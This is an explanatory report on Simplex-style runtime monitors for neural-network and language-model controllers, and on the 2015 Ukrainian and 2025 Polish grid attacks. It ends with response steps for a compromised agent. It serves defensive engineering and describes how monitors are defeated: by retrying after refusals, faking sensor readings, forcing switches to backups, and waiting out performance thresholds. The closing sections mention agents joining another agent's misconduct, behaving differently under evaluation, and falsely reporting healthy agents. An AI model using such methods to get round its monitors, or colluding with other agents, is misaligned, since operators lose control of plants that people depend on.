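### Learned controllers

In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022) used Simplex to protect a neural network that controlled the voltage of a solar plant on a simulated local grid. The voltage had to stay within 3% of its target. In one set-up, the backup, a conventional controller, took about 102 milliseconds to bring the voltage to its target, compared with 68 for the neural network.

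An attack program searched 100,000 starting states and found 19, across three versions of the grid, in which the neural network made a dangerous mistake. The voltage broke its limit in all 19 when the network ran alone and in none when Simplex protected it. The monitor never switched to the backup in ordinary runs. With a controller built to keep raising the voltage, it switched about three steps, or 9 milliseconds, before the limit, so it didn't switch needlessly early. But the design didn't allow for noise or uncertainty in the grid's behaviour, and doing so would require switching earlier.

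*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removed the need for a verified backup. The backup controller generates a sequence of commands that begins with the main controller's next command and ends in a permanently safe state. The monitor simulates the sequence and accepts it only if it is safe throughout. If it isn't, or if the simulation takes too long, the monitor continues with the last sequence that passed.

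In a simulation of three F-16s on crossing paths, an unverified neural-network system let two of them come within 175 feet of each other. With the monitor, the closest approach was 1,602 feet, just over the required 1,500. With four aircraft, the neural networks alone were safe but kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart, which took them further off course than necessary. The monitor let them come within 1,600 feet of each other and intervened less. Margins this narrow depend on an accurate model of how the aircraft fly. In a 15-aircraft test the closest approach was 1,500.5 feet, so a small error in the model could have put two aircraft closer than the required distance.

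### Language-model controllers

There is less evidence for language-model controllers. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) reports a test in which a language model flew a real drone inside a cage. When the researchers commanded it to fly to a point 30 metres outside the permitted area, the server rejected the command and the drone held its position. A safety pilot could also cut the motors by radio without going through the model or the server. *SAGE-LLM* (2026) found that removing the safety filter from a language-model drone controller made flights much less safe. The filter alone was safer than the two together but completed fewer missions.

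Simplex needs more than an action gate that refuses bad commands, because another controller still has to close the tank's inlet. *ADMITBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models that advise industrial operators, also separates the model from the safety check, but notes that this separation doesn't provide the guarantees of a verified run-time system.

Language models also make it easy to try again after a refusal. Suppose a monitor has a 5% chance of wrongly passing each unsafe command, and its errors are independent. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* that the chance of passing at least one is 40% after ten attempts and 92% after fifty. Their solution is for the monitor to calculate the whole set of safe commands before it receives any proposal. The risk is then the chance that this set contains an unsafe command,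 however often the agent tries. They proved that the resulting limit on risk holds even if an attacker replaces the agent, provided every command must go through the monitor.

### Keeping the attacker out of the monitor and backup

The guarantee fails if the agent can alter the monitor or the backup. Stuxnet, for example, could have altered any backup program on the controllers it infected. The attacker may not need to change the backup, though. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the monitor and backup must both run correctly in every cycle, so crashing the operating system they share with the main controller can be enough to endanger the plant.

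*S3A* (2012) describes a design that puts the monitor and backup controller on a separate chip. The monitor also checks the main computer for signs of intrusion, so it can switch to the backup before an attacker's commands affect the process.

False sensor readings are harder to deal with. If an attacker makes the gauge read 8 m while the tank fills, the monitor won't switch. Wan and colleagues proved that no cleverer monitor can fully compensate. Suppose two states require different decisions. Let *α* be the chance that the monitor permits something unsafe, *β* the chance that it fails to permit something useful and safe, and *δ* a measure from 0 to 1 of how well the sensors distinguish the two states. Then

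*α* + *β* + *δ* ≥ 1

If the attacker makes the readings at a level of 9.3 m identical to those at 8 m, *δ* is 0. A monitor that permits filling 95% of the time at 8 m must then permit it at least 95% of the time at 9.3 m. A separate float switch wired directly to the backup would increase *δ*.

False readings can also make the backup dangerous. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a failed navigation unit that causes Auto GCAS to roll an aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. To prevent this, the system doesn't act if it detects a fault in equipment it relies on. An attacker who could fake such a fault might be able to disable Auto GCAS.

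The backup's equipment has to work too. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that physical failures can change how a plant behaves, so the original design may no longer work. If the tank's inlet valve sticks, the backup may need ten minutes instead of three, and switching at 9.1 m would be too late. Operators should therefore time the backup regularly under realistic conditions.

### When no safe state is close

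Some processes can't reach a safe state quickly. An aeroplane can't stop mid-flight the way a car can stop at the roadside, so its backup might fly it in circles. If a flood could raise the tank by 2 m a minute, the switching level would be 10 − 0.1 − 2 × 4 = 1.9 m, and the main controller would have to keep the tank almost empty. The operator would do better to install a faster valve or a larger overflow channel.

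The monitor also enforces only the limits its designers gave it. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) points out that a safety filter blocks only the violations its model can predict. A compromised agent could keep the tank at a safe level while adding too much chlorine.

### Attacks that force a switch

An attacker may want the backup to take over because it may be less efficient or easier to deceive, like a drone's civil GPS receiver. Repeated switching can also stop useful work. *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (2017) reports tests of a system that regularly restarts its computer and briefly runs only the safety controller. When the attacker took over immediately after each of these periods, a laboratory helicopter stayed safe but made no progress along its path.

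In the tank, an attacker who adds 0.5 m to the reading can trigger the backup at a true level of about 8.6 m. If the attacker keeps raising the reading, the backup will keep the inlet closed while customers drain the tank. Engineers therefore need to verify that the backup keeps the tank from running dry as well as from overflowing.

Requiring two gauges to agree before switching would prevent this attack, but it would let an attacker who controlled one gauge block a necessary switch. Three gauges on separate networks are better because the monitor can use the middle reading, which one false gauge can't control. Staff should also investigate any switch they can't explain.

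### Handing control back

In the original design, the backup stays in control permanently once it takes over, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019). Many later designs hand control back. If they do so as soon as the process is back inside the switching boundary, control may switch repeatedly between the two controllers, which wears out valves and motors.

The usual remedy is to make the condition for returning to the main controller stricter than the condition for staying with it. For example, the tank's operator might want at least five minutes without another switch. In that time, the level could rise 1 m and the sensor's error could change from 0.1 m too low to 0.1 m too high. The main controller should therefore resume only when the reading is below 9.1 − 1 − 0.2 = 7.9 m. Damare and colleagues used a similar rule, and their neural network regained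 control after an average of 7 to 19 steps, or less than a tenth of a second.

They also retrained the network while the backup was in control. With the two stricter return rules, the retrained networks handled all 19 dangerous states safely, but with the loosest rule they still failed in some. Although retraining can correct a network's unintentional errors, it won't remove an intruder from the system.

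A safe water level is therefore not enough reason to return control to a compromised agent. In *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) design the switching logic to keep the main controller active for as long as possible, which is a poor aim if an attacker may be running it. In *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026), by contrast, the monitor rejects every further action after a violation, and the language model can't override it.

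If only staff can reverse a switch to the backup, forced switching does more damage, because one false reading could sideline a healthy agent until they arrive. A reasonable compromise is to return control to the agent automatically if a storm raised the water and the agent was already trying to lower it. If the agent proposed a command that would have left the tank in an unrecoverable state, a person should check its software, credentials and inputs before returning control.

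### Many controllers switching at once

Engineers usually verify a backup controller on the assumption that the rest of the grid is behaving normally. That assumption fails if many sites switch to their backups at once. Suppose 300 battery sites are each absorbing 2 megawatts of midday solar power, and each site's backup stops the battery from charging when it takes over. Other equipment can easily absorb the extra 2 megawatts from one site, but if all 300 switch within a minute, the surplus is 600 megawatts, which could raise the grid's frequency enough for generators to disconnect. A faulty update or a false signal sent to every site could cause this even if each monitor worked as designed.

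Random delays would spread out the switches, but each monitor would have to switch earlier. In the tank, a delay of up to five minutes would lower the switching level from 9.1 m to 8.1 m. Backups that reduce charging gradually would help, as would backups that respond to the grid's frequency. Damare and colleagues tested a backup of this kind, but only to protect one solar plant on a grid with at most three power sources.

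*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) gives each member of a group its own monitor and backup controller, but Mehmood and colleagues used one central monitor for 12 simulated robots. The monitor rejected ten proposed plans, and each time all the robots switched to the stored plan together. None collided, because the monitor had checked the stored plan for the whole group. A grid operator could use a central monitor for its battery sites in the same way, but the monitor would need accurate data from every site and would be as attractive a target as a central halt switch.

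## Ukraine's 2015 blackout and the rules for running without the compromised system

If no backup controller can take over automatically, people have to run the plant by hand. Three Ukrainian electricity companies had to do this on 23 December 2015, after intruders used the companies' own SCADA software to cut off about 225,000 customers. The intruders appear to have worked manually rather than through automated programs, but staff faced the same problem that a hijacked agent would cause. A system they relied on was sending valid commands that they had not given.

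### What the operators saw

The intrusion began about nine months before the blackout. *Ukraine Cyber-Induced Power Outage* (Whitehead, Owens and colleagues, 2016) describes emails that appeared to come from the energy ministry, with attachments that installed the BlackEnergy 3 malware. The attackers stole staff passwords and used them to log in through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection for remote access. The VPN did not require a second proof of identity. The attackers then spent months studying the control systems.

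At 3:30 p.m. on 23 December, breakers began to open at the first company. The attack on the second company started a minute later, and the third at about 4:00. Operators watched cursors move across their screens and open breakers, but could not stop them. At 4:10, staff at one company disabled an administrator account that the intruders were using, but they carried on with a second one. Staff later shut down the whole SCADA system and finally the VPN. One company disabled remote access, but only in time to save one substation.

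The attackers did most of the damage with equipment and software that the companies used every day.

| Tool | Normal use | Use in the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SCADA screens | Opening and closing breakers | Cutting off substations |
| VPN and remote-access software | Letting staff work from elsewhere | Controlling the operators' workstations |
| Remote management of backup power supplies | Maintenance | Scheduling power cuts to the companies' own servers and a telephone system |
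| Firmware updates for communication devices at substations | Correcting faults | Making the devices useless, so that remote commands could not get through |

Only the first two caused the blackout, and the others delayed the recovery. The attackers also used a program called KillDisk to wipe computers, and flooded call centres with automated calls. The Kyiv company said the calls slowed its response, because with its screens off it depended on customers to report where the power was out. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), from the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre (E-ISAC) and the security training institute SANS, says the calls were more likely meant to frustrate customers than to slow the response.

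E-ISAC and SANS count at least 27 substations across the three companies. They consider that figure too low, and it must be, because their report lists 30 at the Kyiv company alone. Whitehead and colleagues give more than 50 substations and a loss of over 130 megawatts.

The outline of the attack is well established, although some details rest on staff accounts. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* draws on interviews at six Ukrainian organisations, and the US team could not independently review the technical evidence. SANS analysts saw malware samples and some SCADA logs, but nobody had recorded network traffic during the attack. The US government has attributed the attack to Russian state hackers.

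### Why manual operation worked

Technicians drove to the substations, operated the equipment by hand, and restored power within about six hours. The Kyiv company reported a three-hour outage. The control systems took far longer to recover. Two months later, when the US alert first appeared, all three companies were still running under constraints, and the manufacturer of the damaged communication devices had been unable to repair them.

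Manual operation was possible because the attackers had wrecked computers and communication links but left the breakers working, so crews could close them on site without the control room. The companies also had enough people who knew how to do this. Suppose a company has 50 substations to visit and each takes a crew an hour, including the drive. Ten crews would finish in five hours, but two crews would need 25.

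A year later, attackers cut off a substation belonging to Ukraine's national grid company. Slowik (2018) reports that the company switched to manual mode and began restoring power in 30 minutes. Its job was much easier than the 2015 recovery because it had to restore one substation instead of dozens.

Neither case shows that people can replace every automatic system. A person can close a breaker and leave it closed for months, but a controller that adjusts generation every few seconds needs an automatic replacement, such as a Simplex backup. E-ISAC and SANS also rate the 2015 blackout's national impact as low. A utility that lost remote control of its whole network at once would need many more crews or have to restore the network in small sections that can run separately.

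### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, in freezing weather, attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar sites, two plants that produce both heat and electricity, and a manufacturer. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency response team, most of the wind and solar sites used a controller with a default password. The attackers logged in and installed corrupted firmware, which made the controllers restart endlessly. The distribution companies lost contact with the sites, but they kept generating electricity.

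Some of these controllers could check the digital signature on new firmware, but nobody had switched the feature on. The signature check also had a flaw that would have let an attacker bypass it.

At the larger heat plant, a program designed to destroy files had already started on more than 100 computers when security software stopped it. Antivirus software had missed the program, but another detector caught it by monitoring decoy files for changes. Legitimate programs have little reason to touch such files, so this kind of detector should cause few false alarms.

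The attack on the smaller plant, which supplies heat to about 50,000 people, shows how a compromise can spread between organisations that have no dealings with each other. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) traces the attackers from a wind farm's firewall to its mobile router, which gave them access to a private mobile network that a distribution company used to communicate with remote sites. Any device on that network could contact any other, and the attackers found one, a controller at the heat plant, that still had its default password. They used it to reach the plant's control network.

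They explored the plant's network for a week. On the morning of 29 December they stopped several PLCs and locked them with new passwords, which shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system. Staff reset the PLCs to their factory settings and reloaded the control programs from backups. The outage was short, and no customer lost heat or electricity.

The staff did not know they were under attack. Contractors were doing maintenance at the time, so the plant blamed them and reported the shutdown for information only. CERT Polska investigated because it knew of the other attacks that day. Otherwise, the shutdown might have stayed on record as a contractor's mistake.

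| | Ukraine, 2015 | Polish wind and solar sites | Smaller Polish heat plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attackers did | Opened breakers through SCADA | Disabled the controllers that communicated with the grid | Stopped PLCs and changed their passwords |
| What customers lost | Power, for up to six hours | Nothing | Nothing |
| What operators lost | Remote control and their view of the grid | Remote contact with the sites | A turbine and water treatment, briefly |
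| What kept or restored service | Crews working by hand | Generation that continued without remote contact | Factory resets and backups |

The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* quotes a senior minister as saying that the attacks in Poland came "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people. But CERT Polska's account of the wind and solar sites cites analyses showing that the grid would have remained stable even if all 30 had stopped generating. The Record also reports that a formal attribution in July 2026 blamed Russia's Federal Security Service for the wider attacks, while CERT Polska's follow-up did not attribute the one on the smaller plant.

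CERT Polska's only evidence of AI use comes from the attack on the manufacturer, where a language model probably wrote one function in the file-destroying program. The function seems to have been meant to work faster than overwriting whole files, but it was much slower. Recovery took longer at the British gas-turbine plant that attackers hit in 2026 than it did in Poland, and the British plant was offline for four days.

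### Eight steps after an alarm

These cases suggest a sequence of steps for dealing with a compromised agent. Suppose a language-model agent controls the pumps that fill a town's reservoir, and a detector flags its commands.

1. Confirm the alarm through a channel the agent can't influence, such as a call to someone who can read the gauge at the reservoir. Most alarms may be false, and a compromised system may show false readings on its own screens.
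2. Limit the agent's authority, for example by letting it propose pump settings but not apply them. If the alarm turns out to be false, staff can restore its permissions in seconds.
3. Revoke its credentials, including every account it can use and every session it has open. In Ukraine, the intruders needed only one spare account to continue.
4. Isolate it from the network. It may have created other accounts or started programs that don't need the revoked credentials.
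5. Move to the fallback, which could be a float switch that controls the pumps or a person who starts them by hand. The town will go on using water during the investigation.
6. Preserve the logs and a copy of the agent's memory before anyone resets a machine. They may show how the attacker got in and which other systems acted on the agent's false messages.
7. Restore the agent from a version that predates the compromise, give it new credentials and close the route the attacker used. If the route stays open, the attacker can simply repeat the attack.
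8. Readmit the agent in stages. It might first only read data, then propose settings, then apply them with approval, and finally act alone within narrow limits. If staff have missed part of the compromise, it can do less damage in the early stages.

Operators need to prepare for all this before an attack. CISA's alert on Ukraine advises them to write and practise plans that assume the control system is actively working against safe operation. A plan for an ordinary breakdown may depend on the screens and commands that an attacker controls.

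### Where the steps conflict

Confirming an alarm takes time the operator may not have. In Ukraine, 40 minutes passed between the first breaker opening and the first disabled account. An AI model in Booz Allen's laboratory reached the control zone in less than 20 minutes. The operator should therefore limit the agent's authority as soon as a serious alarm sounds and confirm the alarm afterwards. Steps that are harder to undo, such as isolating the agent, can wait for confirmation unless damage is already under way.

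Isolating a compromised system can also prevent operators from monitoring the grid. When the Ukrainian companies shut down SCADA, they stopped the intruders but lost their remaining view of the grid. As a milder first response, E-ISAC and SANS suggest that staff pause all commands from machines they no longer trust. CISA's alert recommends monitoring through a data diode, a device that physically allows data to travel in only one direction, because an intruder may be able to change a "read only" setting in software. A diode installed between the substations and a separate display would let operators see the grid after cutting every path for commands, unless the display took its data from the compromised SCADA server.

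When an agent is controlling equipment, steps 4 and 5 have to happen together. If staff isolate the pump agent while the pumps are running, and no float switch or person takes over, the reservoir may overflow.

Restoring service quickly can destroy evidence. At the smaller Polish plant, the factory resets shortened the outage but erased the PLCs' logs, and the manufacturer confirmed that nobody could recover them. The attackers also disabled the controller they had used to enter the plant and reset the wind farm's firewall. Investigators needed more than three months to reconstruct the attack, with help from a router whose older software had kept its event log through a factory reset. Plant staff were right to put the turbine first, particularly as they didn't suspect an attack. A separate computer that received copies of the logs as the PLCs wrote them would have preserved the logs without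 prolonging the outage.

The same plant also began restoring its systems at about 7:30 a.m., before it had removed the attackers. They stayed in the network until about 10:10 and could have stopped the PLCs again. A plant that can't delay recovery should at least disconnect its outside links before it reloads any software.

Revoking credentials is harder when other people or systems share them. CERT Polska reports that Polish energy companies commonly reuse the same accounts and passwords at several sites. Cancelling a shared password in an emergency may lock out a company's own engineers and healthy agents, but delaying leaves the attacker with access to every site that uses it.

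### Two sets of official guidance

Two documents from government security agencies are directly relevant to these steps. Nine agencies from seven countries published CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) in December 2025. Six agencies from five countries published the guidance on agentic AI from ASD's ACSC in May 2026. The table shows what each document recommends for the eight steps.

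| Step | CISA, December 2025 | ASD's ACSC, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm | Compare AI output with other sensors | Use several independent monitors to check agents' reports against system logs |
| Limit authority | Keep a person involved when AI controls equipment | Restrict permissions automatically after unexpected behaviour |
| Revoke credentials | General advice on access control | Use short-lived credentials and refuse any key not in a trusted registry |
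| Isolate | Send data out of the plant without giving AI lasting access into it | Keep agents in separate parts of the network |
| Fall back | Set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems and plan how to bypass or replace the AI | Have agents stop and consult a person when uncertain, and keep some functions working after a failure |
| Preserve logs | Record the AI's inputs and outputs under its own identity | Give agents no write access to logs |
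| Restore | Maintain a known good state and restore from backup | Keep earlier versions and roll back to known good behaviour |
| Readmit | Test outside the live plant first | Increase access and autonomy in phases |

Together, the two documents cover most of the sequence. The later one covers permissions, credentials and logs better, while the earlier one is more useful for keeping a physical process running.

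The two documents fit together less well for an agent that controls equipment. ASD's ACSC writes mainly about office and business computing and advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. It refers readers to the December document for governing AI in industrial plants. That document permits AI to control equipment but advises operators to limit this unless a person is involved. It also says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plants. An operator who followed both documents strictly would not let a language-model agent run the reservoir's pumps alone.

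### Thresholds and approval

CISA asks operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for instance when the AI's performance or safety falls below an acceptable level, but it doesn't suggest any values. Its fictional example of an AI system that predicts generator failures includes an 80% limit on network use and a target of 25% less downtime, but doesn't specify when staff should stop using the AI.

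A performance threshold would also miss an attacker who waits, because a compromised pump agent could keep the reservoir at the right level for months before emptying it. The operator therefore needs triggers based on evidence of tampering as well as on results. Staff might return to the float switch if the agent's machine fails remote attestation, if the action gate blocks two dangerous commands in an hour, or if the agent's reported water level differs from an independent gauge by more than 30 centimetres. These values are illustrative, and each operator would have to set its own based on the size of its reservoir and the usual errors of its gauges.

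Both documents recommend human approval for important actions. ASD's ACSC adds that designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. CISA warns that when AI directly controls a process, a problem can grow before anyone notices it.

After the Ukrainian attack, E-ISAC and SANS suggested software that asks the operator to confirm each breaker command. But the intruders controlled the operators' workstations, so they might have been able to click the confirmation too. Approval should come from a separate device or a second person. E-ISAC and SANS also proposed limiting each workstation to one area, and the same limit would work for agents. With that limit, someone who takes over the machine for the eastern breakers can't open the western ones.

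### Automatic restrictions, logs and rollback

ASD's ACSC recommends rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, which would carry out the second step without waiting for staff. The restriction has to be mild, though, because false alarms will trigger it, and an attacker might trigger it on purpose to sideline a healthy agent. Requiring approval for the agent's commands would be tolerable after a false alarm, but cutting the agent off each time might not be.

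ASD's ACSC recommends placing agents where they can't write to logs, and having a person review any request to delete records before it is carried out. These measures would stop an agent from hiding its own actions, but they would not have prevented the loss of the Polish logs, which were erased when staff and attackers reset the devices that stored them. CERT Polska recommends central logging for devices that connect a plant to a private mobile network, and E-ISAC and SANS recommend it throughout the control system.

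Rollback depends on having a version from before the compromise. The attackers behind the Ukrainian blackout had been inside the companies' networks for more than six months, and the larger Polish heat plant had signs of intrusion from March 2025, nine months before the attack. If a utility keeps backups for only 30 days, all of them could contain an intruder's changes. E-ISAC and SANS therefore recommend keeping locked-away copies of control programs and firmware, and recording hashes of software installers so that staff can check them before use.

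Rolling back the software also doesn't restore the plant's physical state. Reloading last month's pump program does not refill the reservoir, so staff have to bring the water back to a level the agent can manage before they let it resume.

ASD's ACSC advises setting agents to stop and consult a person when they are uncertain. This is sensible for an agent that approves invoices, but it could be dangerous if an operator applied it literally to a physical process. An agent that controls pumps or generators should hand over to the fallback before it stops.

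### Lost manual skills

CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. It recommends training, written procedures for all operations, and keeping people involved in decisions, partly to give them practice. The Ukrainian recovery depended on these manual skills. A company that replaced most of its field crews with remote control and AI could take days to restore power, even with the same breakers.

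The guidance doesn't specify how often staff should practise or how long a plant should be able to run by hand. A water utility could test manual operation by running part of its network for a shift with the agent disconnected and the SCADA screens covered. It should also cut off the normal phone lines for part of the exercise, since the attackers in Ukraine disrupted those too. This would show how many people manual operation needs, which is hard to estimate from a written plan.

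### What the guidance leaves open

Neither document puts the steps in order or explains what to do when they conflict. An operator who has read both would still have to decide whether to isolate an agent that is the only means of monitoring a reservoir, and who has the authority to make that decision at night. ASD's ACSC describes how to introduce an agent in phases, but gives no specific test for readmitting one after a compromise. Unlike a new agent, a restored one may have memories, accounts or messages to other agents that staff have missed, so readmission should require stronger evidence.

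Neither document is binding. CISA's states that any action under it is voluntary, and ASD's ACSC describes its own as general material that nobody should rely on as legal advice. Existing laws still apply, but they may not cover the most useful reports. CERT Polska wants companies to report unexplained failures as well as confirmed attacks, because the smaller heat plant's report for information led to the discovery. The Record notes that the EU's cybersecurity law, NIS2, has more limited reporting requirements.

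### When another agent notices first

An agent may notice that a cooperating agent has been compromised before any person does. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, tells Claude not to help other AI systems, including copies of itself, evade human oversight. It also tells Claude to report such behaviour to the people it works for, even if they haven't asked.

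Instructing an agent to behave a certain way doesn't guarantee that it will. The attack on Hugging Face shows that agents may join in another agent's misconduct instead of reporting it, although it involved OpenAI's models and so doesn't test Anthropic's instructions. Passing a laboratory test would also give limited reassurance, because ASD's ACSC warns that agents may behave differently when someone is evaluating them.

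Operators should also be careful about acting on such reports, because a compromised agent could falsely report a healthy one to get it shut down. If the pump agent reports that the agent forecasting water demand has been hijacked, staff should treat the report like any other alarm. They can require approval for both agents' commands, then compare the forecast with the flow meters before deciding which agent to isolate.
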